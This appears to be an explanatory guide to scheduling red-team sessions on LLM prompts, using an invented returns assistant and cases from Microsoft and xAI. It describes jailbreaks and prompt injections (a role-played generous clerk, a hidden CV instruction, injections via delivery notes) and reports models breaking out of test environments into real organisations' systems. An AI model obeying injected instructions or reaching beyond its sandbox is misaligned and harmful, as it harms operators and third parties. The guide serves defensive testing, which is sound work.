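# Running regular red-team sessions on LLM prompts: how often, who attacks and defends, and how much time to spend

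## What is tested, and why once is not enough

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user would. The practice comes from information security, and companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) have adopted it. One of their targets is the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do in a given product. A team can run these tests once, before launch, or schedule short, regular sessions in which colleagues attack their own application, write down what broke, fix it and attack again.

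### What the model receives

A customer's question in a shop's chat window is only part of the text the model receives. The application puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question, and customers normally never see them. It may also add documents from a database. If the model has tools, the application adds their results too. Tools are functions, such as an order search or a payment, that the model triggers by writing a request in a set format. The model receives all of this as one stream of text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

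Developers can mark where one part of a prompt ends and the next begins, and model makers train their models to give instructions priority over data, but neither measure creates a real boundary. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a harmless demonstration in which the system prompt tells the model to translate a text from English into French, the user's text tells it to disregard that and answer with a silly phrase, and the model obeys the user's text.

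In this invented example, a retailer runs a returns assistant on its website, with one system prompt about a page long. Customers may return goods within 30 days, refunds go only to the card used for payment, and the assistant must not discuss anyone else's order. The assistant has two tools. One retrieves an order's items, dates and any delivery notes, and the other issues refunds. Six people (three developers, a product manager and two people from customer service) look after the assistant alongside their other work, and each can spare one hour a week to attack it.

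Many real applications are more complex than this. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes a single user query that passes through five steps: a safety check, classification of what the user wants, rewriting, answering and formatting. Each step has its own prompt, and each prompt is a possible target.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In the invented shop, a customer whose 30-day return window closed last week might ask the assistant to play a generous clerk who accepts late returns. The request is a jailbreak if the assistant stays in character and approves the return.

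Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The attacker need not be the user, because the text can come from a document included in the prompt. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model does so.

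Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* notes that people often mix up the two terms. The two do overlap, since a user can type an injection straight into the chat window. For a team planning an attack, the useful difference is that jailbreaks arrive through the conversation, while injections can arrive through any field that an outsider can write in and the model later receives, including the delivery notes in the returns assistant.

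An attack can do more damage when the assistant has tools. David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. An assistant with a refund tool can lose the retailer money, whereas one that could only talk would embarrass it.

### How this differs from a benchmark and a penetration test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which makes models easy to compare. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI Red Team, treats benchmarks and red teaming as complementary. But a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already defined, and usually outside the context of a particular product. No public benchmark contains the invented retailer's 30-day rule. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* also explains that developers can patch a model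 against the published questions, so a low score shows weaknesses but a perfect score does not show that the model is secure. Red teamers look for new failures, and one successful attack proves that a failure is possible.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on conventional security, including servers, networks, passwords and code. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a flaw that such a test should catch. A video-processing product that used generative AI relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and a specially made video file could make the server request internal resources. The product's team updated the component and cut it off from the network, whereas rewording prompts would not have helped.

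According to Microsoft's 2023 account of its AI Red Team, traditional security red teams mostly play malicious attackers, while AI red teams also play ordinary users who get a bad answer by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker deliberately elicits it.

Red-teaming prompts overlaps with conventional security testing. In one operation, Microsoft used prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions and generate a script that ran them, then extracted private user data. A team that attacks its prompts every week still needs a penetration test, especially if the model can move money.

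### The prompt and its surroundings change

Developers rewrite system prompts in response to feedback, and in Microsoft's experience AI applications change faster than traditional software. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* says a team has to repeat its red-team exercises after changing the system prompt, because it can only find out the effect of the change by testing. This is a vendor's experience and not a measurement, but it is plausible. Suppose the invented retailer adds a sentence in December that gives Christmas presents a longer return window. The assistant's main rule now has an exception, and a customer in March can try to persuade the assistant that it applies to them.

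The system around the prompt can also change while the prompt stays the same. If the retailer's warehouse adds a free-text comment field to its order records, the order-lookup tool starts passing text written by strangers to the model.

### The provider changes the model

Most companies rent their model from a provider, which replaces it from time to time, sometimes with notice. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, tells customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. Under one of Microsoft's update policies, the customer's application then moves to the new version automatically. Under another, it stays on the old version and stops working when that version is retired.

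Providers retire model versions twelve to eighteen months after general release, according to *AI Assurance*. OpenAI's GPT-5 fits that range. The version dated August 2025 leaves the company's API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The usual advice, which appears in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to pin a fixed version where the provider allows it and to rerun the tests after every model update. Pinning gives a team some control over when it switches models, but the team still has to switch before the pinned version is retired.

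Other changes come without notice, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects cases. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that three faults on its side had degraded Claude Sonnet 4, while customers' interface to the model stayed the same. One of the faults, a routing error, affected up to 16 per cent of requests. Earlier, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Neither case concerns jailbreaks, so both show only that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues also ran 25 prompts of their own on several Claude models. One database function passed every check on one day and failed a safety check the next, which they read as a sign of a silent update. With so few runs, the difference could as easily be chance, and they concede that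 an outsider can seldom tell the two apart.

Newer models may be harder to break on average, but there are exceptions. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower attack success rates (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result) for newer models overall. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found the newest of three Anthropic models the easiest to break, though the attacks on it used a different attacker model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's Gemma models and reports attack success rates of 19.0 per cent for Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent for Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent for Gemma 4. That comparison used three runs per model, which is too few to establish more than the direction of change.

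A team changing models also wants to know whether its old attacks remain a good test. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined this in a controlled experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small base models, three trained separately on each of 25 data mixtures, and made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 models. Versions of the same base model broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), but models from separate base runs on the same data agreed less (0.811). The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27 per cent of these separate-run pairs, compared with 67 per cent of pairs that shared a base model.

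Those models have at most a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. The correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93 per cent as often on another from a separate run. The Gemma comparison is much less reassuring, because attacks that drew harmful content from one generation did the same to another in only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of cases. Part of the gap arises because Chang and colleagues count every reply that is not a refusal, and in the Gemma work that looser count inflates the apparent carry-over six- to sixteenfold. Successive generations also differ in far more than chance variation between training runs. A retailer that moves to a new model is closer to the Gemma case, so its old attacks will probably miss many of the new model's weaknesses.

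### The same input can give different outputs

Even if nobody has changed the prompt or the model, a second session can find what the first one missed, because the model chooses each token partly by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters), with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests were refused under some settings and got partial or full help under others. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the result changed for 5 to 12 per cent, though Larsen attributes some of this to the LLM that graded the replies. For a red team, the fact that answers vary matters more than the exact percentages. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and the requests included no jailbreak,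 so the percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial model would behave under attack.

If a trick gets an undeserved refund from the invented returns assistant one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail and will then probably dismiss it. A customer who tries it twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one refund. Testers therefore need to repeat a promising attack before they dismiss it, and a session that found nothing is weak evidence of safety, even if nothing has changed since.

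### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including both bare models and complete applications such as copilots and plugins. It found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, or better, so six people without a research laboratory can do useful work. Automation helps testers try many variants and estimate how often a failure occurs, and Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, for this. People still have to decide which risks matter and judge the doubtful answers.

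The last lesson is that securing AI systems is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from the economics of computer security that no system withstands an attacker with enough resources, so defenders can realistically aim only to make an attack cost more than it brings in. They also cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes that prompt harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. They recommend break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of attack and repair, and which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. Because a repair can introduce a new weakness, they suggest that continual attack and defence may work better than a single round.

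Opinions differ on how far this can go, but repeated testing is needed either way. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to end up like the buffer overflow, a notorious software flaw of the early 2000s that engineers have since largely contained. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it and advises against using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable.

The Microsoft record is weaker evidence for a standing routine than its size suggests, though. Its eighty-odd operations covered more than 100 products, an average of less than one operation per product, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the same people return to the same prompt every month. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare products tested repeatedly with products tested once. Microsoft's red team also only finds the problems and leaves the repairs to the product teams, whereas the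 six people in the invented shop must do both.

### One turn of the routine

In the invented shop, one turn might go as follows. Before the session, someone writes a short charter naming the target (the refund tool), the harm (a refund after the 30 days) and the time allowed. During the session, an attacker posing as a customer tries to get such a refund from a test copy of the assistant that cannot pay real money. A defender, who is responsible for the prompt and its safeguards, explains what the assistant should have done, and a recorder keeps the log and tracks the time. The attacker gets a late refund. A colleague follows the steps in the log and gets one too, which makes it a finding, a weakness that someone other than its discoverer can reproduce. Afterwards, the defender changes the refund tool to check the purchase date itself, so enforcing the limit no longer depends on the model.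 The team then repeats the attack with a few variations and sends some ordinary requests to check for false refusals, legitimate returns that the assistant now wrongly turns down. They add the attack to the regression tests, which automatically replay old findings after every change. The next session takes place on schedule, or sooner if something important has changed, and a different team member attacks under a new charter.

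## Choosing the target and setting the rules of a session

A team can attack only a small part of an application in an hour, so it has to choose that part beforehand. The team starts by listing what the application can do and what it must never do.

### Listing and ranking the harms

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends first listing what goes into the model, where the output goes and what other components do with it. The guide also recommends recording which permissions the plug-ins have. A checklist in an annex includes the system prompt, the existing filters and the results of any red teaming by other organisations.

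In the invented shop, the team can draw much of both lists from the assistant's two tools and the three rules in its system prompt. To find harms that nobody has written down, the team can go through the seven topics the institute considers essential: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. Under misinformation, for instance, the team might note that the assistant could misstate the returns policy to an honest customer.

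The institute recommends ranking these harms in a joint discussion. People who know the attacks describe what is possible, technical staff judge how feasible it is, and managers estimate the damage to the business. In the invented shop, the three developers can score ease, while the product manager and the two people from customer service score damage. Their ranking, on scales from 1 to 3, might look like this:

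| Harm (invented example) | Damage | Ease | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after the 30 days | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Disclosure of another customer's order | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Refund to a card not used for the payment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong statement of the returns policy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A late refund costs little, but any customer can ask for one, and a trick that works can spread. The wrong-card refund scores low on ease because the refund tool has no field for a card number. These scores are guesses until somebody has tried the attacks, and multiplying them gives a rare disaster the same rank as a frequent nuisance. Every harm with a damage score of 3 should therefore get a session eventually, even if its combined score is low. System prompt disclosure stays on the list because, as the institute points out, a harmless leak can help an attacker prepare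 a worse attack.

A team can use published rankings to find harms it has overlooked. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency (giving an AI system too much power to act on its own) third. Practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents made up the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts to block it, which is plausible, but the incident data would look the same if the voters had overrated the risk. A team should trust its own estimate of damage over a general list.

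Tools deserve particular attention in that estimate. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. One warning sign is a vendor that tests only what the model writes and not its tool calls. For its first session, the invented team picks the late refund and leaves the disclosure of orders for the next.

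### The charter

The charter states this choice in a few lines that everyone can read before the session starts. It has to define success precisely. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing begins. Suppose the returns assistant promises a late refund but never calls the refund tool. If the team hasn't already decided whether that counts, the attacker will call it a success, the defender will disagree, and they'll spend part of the hour arguing.

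A complete charter for the returns assistant could read as follows:

| Item | Charter (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Target | The refund tool, through the chat window |
| Harm | A refund for an order more than 30 days old |
| Success | The assistant sends the refund tool a request for such an order. A promise without a request is a lesser failure. |
| Attacker's position | A customer whose 30 days ended last week. The attacker knows the system prompt but types only what a customer could type. |
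| Out of scope | Delivery notes, other customers' orders, the live website, floods of messages |
| Environment | Test copy with the current live prompt and model version. The recorder checks its isolation before the start. |
| Time | One hour, including the written findings |
| People | Attacker: a customer service colleague. Defender: the developer responsible for the prompt. Recorder: a second developer. |
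| Stopping | Anyone may stop the session. The product manager decides whether it resumes. |
| Urgent findings | The recorder phones the product manager at once. |
| Repairs | The defender may change the prompt and the refund tool. The product manager approves changes to the returns policy. |

The institute distinguishes black-box tests, in which the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the system, from white-box tests, in which the attacker has its design, so the rules need to state the attacker's position. A black-box test comes closest to an outsider's view. The rented model is a black box to the six colleagues, but they know the system prompt and can't forget it, so the honest course is to let them use that knowledge and restrict only what they type.

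Delivery notes are a promising route for an injection, but they are out of scope because an attacker who tries both routes within the hour will probably explore neither properly. The notes can have their own charter later. From one session to the next, mainly the first five lines of the charter and the people change.

### The Japanese guide's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute designed its process for a comprehensive exercise before release, which is much larger than a weekly one-hour session. It revised the guide in March 2025 (version 1.10) after trying the method on an LLM system that retrieves documents. The trial suggests the steps are workable, but it doesn't show which ones a small team could skip.

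For exercises on a single theme after release, the institute lets teams select and adapt the steps, and it leaves the selection to them. The invented shop might choose as follows:

| Process | Step | In a one-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | 1. Decide to launch the red team | Once for the whole routine |
| | 2. Allocate money and people, and hire outsiders if necessary | Once for the whole routine |
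| | 3. Study the system, set the scope and schedule | Scope every time, the rest when the system changes |
| | 4. Prepare the test environment | Every time |
| | 5. Confirm whom to alert if something goes wrong | Once, with the name in every charter |
| Planning and conducting attacks | 6. Develop risk scenarios | Keep the ranked list of harms current |
| | 7. Develop attack scenarios | Shorten to the charter |
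| | 8. Carry out the attacks | Every time |
| | 9. Keep records | Every time |
| | 10. Announce the end, close temporary accounts, restore relaxed defences | Every time |
| Reporting and improvement | 11. Analyse the results | Every time, briefly |
| | 12. Write a report and let stakeholders review it | Drop, since the log replaces it |
| | 13. Write a final report | Drop, but tell management about serious findings |
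| | 14. Plan and make improvements | For every finding |
| | 15. Check the improvements and test again if necessary | For every finding |

The formal reports are the easiest step to drop, because the people who make the repairs attended the session or can read its log. Some other short steps are much riskier to skip. For example, a developer who switches off a filter for the session and forgets to switch it back on leaves the application weaker than before. Weekly sessions repeat that risk, so it is better to leave the defences on unless the charter requires otherwise.

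Part of the attack can also happen before the hour starts. In the institute's method, attackers first try a wide range of known techniques on the model, then tailor the successful ones to the application and attack the whole system. An automated tool can do the first step in advance, but a person has to check its results because many are false positives.

Independence is harder for a small team to achieve. The institute requires the person who plans and conducts the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for developing and providing the application. That manager supplies information and a test environment, helps to assess the business risk and afterwards takes responsibility for the improvement plan. All six people in the invented shop look after the assistant, so none of them is independent. They can at least prevent whoever last changed the prompt from writing the charter,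 since that person may steer the session towards the parts they trust. This is a weak substitute, because close colleagues tend to share assumptions. The institute suggests engaging a third party if an organisation has no suitable people of its own, and a small team could reserve that expense for its most damaging harms.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, divides the work into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It is separate from the *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide*, which OWASP (2025) announced in January 2025. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the draft was open for public comment, so some details may have changed.

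Ten of the Japanese guide's fifteen steps cover preparation or follow-up, and the institute specifies who makes decisions and who fixes problems. Five of OWASP's eight phases, from reconnaissance to impact assessment, cover the attack and its consequences, so a team that already knows who is responsible for what will probably get more practical help from OWASP's phases.

A team attacking its own application can skip most of the reconnaissance. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring a system's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests, but the team can look that up in its own settings. It can map the attack surface (every point where someone can reach or influence the system) once, then update the map when the application changes.

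In the persistence phase, the team tests whether a successful attack can outlast a single chat, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The Japanese guide has no separate step for this. The phase is still relevant to the returns assistant, even though it remembers nothing between chats, because a delivery note stays in the order record and any instruction hidden in it reaches the model again whenever someone looks up that order. A charter that covers delivery notes should therefore include a second chat to see whether the attack still works.

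Impact assessment can shrink to a brief discussion of what a real attacker would have gained. Remediation can't be shortened as much, because the team has to find a way to detect each confirmed attack and add the attack to the regression tests. Like the manual and the Japanese guide, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts objectives and scope before any attack. The guides agree, but this is only expert opinion. Still, a charter takes so little time to write that a team would need a good reason to omit it.

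### A test copy that cannot do real damage

Attacks on a live application can slow it down for customers and interfere with its alarms. Where that is a problem, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests testing in a staging or development environment, but warns that results there may differ from live operation. The test copy of the returns assistant should have the same system prompt, model version, temperature and filters as the live one to keep the difference small.

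The data should be invented. Dummy orders on both sides of the 30-day limit let the team test refusals as well as refunds, and a dummy customer with a name that occurs nowhere else makes a leak easy to recognise. A stand-in for the refund tool accepts the same requests and returns the same confirmations, but logs each request instead of issuing a refund. If it returned a message about test mode, the model might behave differently from how it does with customers.

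The model usually still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider's terms apply to the copy too. The institute tells red teams to comply with the terms of any outside service and to avoid flooding the service with queries where a licence limits their number. Before the first session, someone should check whether the terms permit adversarial testing, and ask the provider if they are unclear. A provider that mistakes the session for abuse might suspend the account. Using a separate account for testing, if the provider allows one, makes it less likely that a suspension will also take the live assistant offline.

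Before anything else, the team should check that the test environment is isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic had started looking after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

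Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Those tests measured hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards removed, so a returns assistant is much less likely to break into anything. But the mistake behind them is an ordinary one, and a developer at the invented shop could make a similar one by copying the live settings, including the key to the real payment system, to the test environment.

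The recorder can check for this in a few minutes. They request a refund for a dummy order and confirm that nothing arrives in the live payment system. They then ask the copy to look up a real order number, which it should fail to find. A developer confirms that the copy can connect only to the model provider and the stand-in tools. The team repeats these checks whenever someone rebuilds the copy or changes its settings.

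### Stopping a session

Before testing starts, the institute wants the red team to agree on the damage it might cause, on stop/go criteria (the conditions for halting or continuing) and on how to repair anything that breaks. Each organisation sets its own criteria. The institute also asks for an escalation flow, which sets out who must be told about a problem and in what order. An organisation that already has one for security incidents can use it.

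A session on the returns assistant should stop at once if a real customer's name, order or payment appears. Anyone present may halt it without giving a reason, because the attacker is absorbed in the attack and may be the last to notice. After a new isolation check, the product manager decides whether to restart.

The institute says the red team must share an urgent and critical weakness immediately, before anyone writes a report. A trick that works on an exact copy of the assistant will probably work on the live one too, so the product manager has to decide whether to switch off automatic refunds until the fix is ready.

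A real attack may also happen during a session, and the institute warns against responding to it wrongly or late. Staff who know colleagues are testing might dismiss a genuine alarm as part of the exercise. Telling them the time and target in advance and labelling the test traffic helps them tell a real attack from a test.

### Signs of a badly chosen scope

If the last five charters name the same harm and the same route, the team is probably repeating itself. A second session on the same target makes sense after a major change, but regression tests can replay old attacks without taking up session time. Lists of stock jailbreaks cause a similar problem. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's vendor criteria penalise vendors for presenting such a list as original work and favour those that design tests for the customer's system and produce new findings. A team can apply the same standard to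 its own charters, since one that would suit any other company's chatbot equally well is not specific enough to the application. The remedy is to return to the ranked list and pick a harm or a route that no session has covered.

A session has a different fault when nobody present has the authority to fix its findings. Suppose a session shows that the order-lookup tool returns any order to anyone who supplies its number. If the warehouse's software team owns that tool, the six colleagues can add a warning to the system prompt, but the weakness will remain. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends giving each AI system's risks a clear owner. The charter's line on repairs applies this advice to a single session. If the charter's author can't name anyone on that line, the team should find the owner and invite them before it attacks.

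However, a serious harm should stay on the list even if it has no owner. The institute advises documenting high-risk scenarios even when a team decides against testing them for ethical or legal reasons. Documenting unowned harms makes sense too, so that management knows about the untested risk and can appoint someone to deal with it.

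## How often to hold sessions

The team needs a fixed schedule, such as an hour every Tuesday, and a list of events that call for an extra session. These events include a rewritten system prompt, a new tool or data source, a new model version, an incident, and a newly published kind of attack. The scheduled sessions can also catch problems that don't follow a known event, such as an unannounced change by the provider or a weakness that has been there since launch.

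### What official bodies ask for

The Japan AI Safety Institute says the first exercise should take place before release, with further ones "periodically" or as needed during operation. It gives no interval in weeks or months, but it does list events that call for another exercise, including new threats, added or changed security measures, further training of the model, changes to the system prompt, and drift. Drift means that changes in the outside world have made the inputs unlike those the developers planned for. The returns assistant might experience it every January, when people try to return gifts that someone else bought.

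The institute also suggests that, after release, teams test one subsystem at a time and then evaluate the whole system. This suits a team with an hour a week, which could spend separate sessions on the refund tool, the order lookup and the delivery notes, then attack all three together.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. It suggests adversarial testing "at a regular cadence", again without specifying an interval, and regular checks that security measures still work. It also suggests that organisations reassess the risks after they fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or connect it to a document search, and when they use an outside model for a purpose that the first tests did not cover.

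AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that act through tools), requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask a certified vendor for evidence from the latest quarterly retest and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. As arc42's *AIUC-1* points out, the company behind the standard is small and commercial, so the standard has less authority than NIST or a government institute. Three months is also the longest gap the standard allows between outside tests, so it is a poor guide to how often a team should attack its own prompt.

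### How long a weakness stays open

A team can get a rough answer from arithmetic. Suppose it holds a session every T weeks, and each session has the same detection chance p (the probability that it finds a given weakness that is present). A weakness that appears at a random moment between two sessions waits T/2 weeks, on average, for the first session that could find it. Every miss adds another T weeks. Finding the weakness takes 1/p sessions on average, so there are 1/p − 1 misses. The mean time for which it stays open is therefore

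T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Suppose a one-hour session has a 0.3 chance of finding the weakness, a figure invented for this example. If the hours are independent, a four-hour session fails only when the weakness goes unfound in all four hours, so the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. The table uses the same calculation for the other long sessions.

| Calendar (invented inputs) | Hours per four weeks | Detection chance | Mean weeks open |
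|---|---|---|---|
| One hour every week | 4 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| One hour every four weeks | 1 | 0.30 | 11.3 |
| Four hours every four weeks | 4 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| Two hours every week | 8 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| Thirteen hours every thirteen weeks | 4 | 0.99 | 6.6 |

Moving from one hour a month to one hour a week cuts the mean time a weakness stays open by three quarters, but nearly all of the gain comes from the extra three hours a month. Putting the same four hours into one monthly session makes the mean only about half a week longer than with weekly sessions. Total hours matter more than spacing, at least up to a gap of about a month. With longer gaps, the T/2 term dominates. A quarterly exercise that found every weakness would still leave the average one open for six and a half weeks.

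Spacing also matters more for weaknesses that are easy to find. If an hour of testing has an 80 per cent chance of finding a weakness, weekly one-hour sessions leave it open for about five days on average, and monthly four-hour sessions leave it open for two weeks. At a 5 per cent chance, either schedule takes between 19 and 20 weeks. Customers are also likely to find the easy weaknesses first, which is a reason to prefer short gaps when the total hours are equal.

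The formula makes several simplifications, and they do not all favour the same calendar:

- Each session needs a charter, an isolation check and three people in one place, so four short sessions lose more time to setting up than one long one.
- People tire. The fourth hour of a session probably finds less than the first, which makes 0.76 too optimistic. A week between sessions gives attackers time to think of something new, although an attacker who returns every week with the same ideas isn't independent of last week either.
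- The clock stops when somebody finds the weakness, but customers can exploit it until the repair is live.
- Every session is supposed to have a chance of finding the weakness. A session on delivery notes will rarely uncover a flaw in the refund rule. If the invented shop works through its five ranked harms in turn, one a week, each harm gets a session only every five weeks, and the mean rises from 2.8 to 14.2 weeks.

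Many weaknesses appear when something changes, on a date the team could have known, so the further assumption that they appear at random moments is often badly wrong.

### Two prompt changes at xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3.15 in the morning Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to its prompt, according to an xAI post reproduced by Neowin. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot began to make claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). After the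 May incident, it reversed the change, promised additional checks and began to publish its prompts so that outsiders could comment on them.

Less than eight weeks later the prompt failed again, for a different reason. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, and the update added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, some without any user asking for them. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk called the fault "a system prompt regression", News From The States reported. Developers use "regression" to mean that something that used to work has broken.

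xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones cause the behaviour, and traced the failure to three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two look like harmless advice on style. But when the post was hateful, matching its tone meant joining in, and xAI found that Grok gave the thread priority over its own values. A team that reserves its extra sessions for changes to "the rules" would have let both lines through.

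No practical schedule could have caught the Grok failures in time. With weekly sessions, the average wait for the next one is three and a half days, and Grok did its damage in less than a day. Only a test before release could have helped. It probably would have in July, because some of the replies went wrong without any provocation. I'm less sure about May, because anyone who bypasses a review can also bypass a red-team session that depends on it.

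xAI said that it normally evaluates and red-teams the bot together with its system prompt before releasing a change. US lawmakers asked the company whether it had followed a different process for the May and July updates, and whether its evaluations had shown any warning signs, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). These are the right questions. If the tests ran and missed the problem, xAI needed better tests. If nobody ran them because the change looked like ordinary code, it needed a better trigger.

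The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. A team can make the same mistake by testing the prompt file when the live application adds other text to it. The test copy therefore has to build its prompt with the same code as the live assistant, and the team should attack that full prompt.

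The same precaution gives the team a dependable trigger for testing. Before each release, the release software can assemble the standing instructions and calculate a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the text does. If the checksum differs from that of the last tested version, the software holds the release until the team has tested the new one. This catches changes that nobody announced, whether a developer edited the prompt or the code upstream. Someone with enough access could still disable the check, so the team should also compare the live instructions with the tested version every day.

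Even with better control of prompt changes, teams would still need regularly scheduled sessions, because users can find new ways to provoke a bot while its instructions stay the same. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again after it produced racist posts in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

### Events that call for an extra session

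For the invented shop, the list of events could look like this:

| Event (invented example) | How the team notices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions change | The checksum differs | Regression tests, then a session on the changed part before release |
| A new tool, data source or text field | The developer adding it tells the team | A session on that route before release |
| A new model version | The provider's notice | Regression tests, then sessions on the two top-ranked harms before the switch |
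| A filter or another safeguard changes | The release software flags it | Regression tests and ordinary requests, then a session if the change removes a protection |
| A customer gets a forbidden result | Customer service or the refund records | An immediate repair, then a session on variations of the attack |
| A new kind of attack is published | One colleague follows security news | That colleague tries it on the test copy, and a session follows if it shows promise |

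Spelling corrections need only the regression tests. Any change to the meaning or tone should get a session, because two of Grok's three lines looked harmless. If a repair is urgent, the team can release it after the regression tests and hold the session the next day. This leaves a gap, but a shorter one than leaving a known weakness open would.

Published attacks need the most screening before they prompt a full session. New jailbreaks appear so often that a session for each would leave no time for anything else, and many won't apply to a returns assistant. One person can try a new attack quickly, but the trial should include several attempts.

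An extra session can replace that week's scheduled one, so that a busy month doesn't double the workload when the developers have the most to do. If extra sessions keep replacing scheduled ones for several weeks, the team should bring back at least one scheduled session, because parts that nobody has changed can still contain old weaknesses.

### The case for fewer sessions

If the prompt, tools and model stay the same for months, weekly sessions repeat tests the team has already run. Earlier fixes have removed the easy weaknesses, so the remaining ones are harder to find. The attackers may then start reusing familiar tricks and finish after an hour with nothing logged. How quickly this happens probably varies from team to team, but a fixed schedule makes it easy to continue without noticing that the sessions have become a routine.

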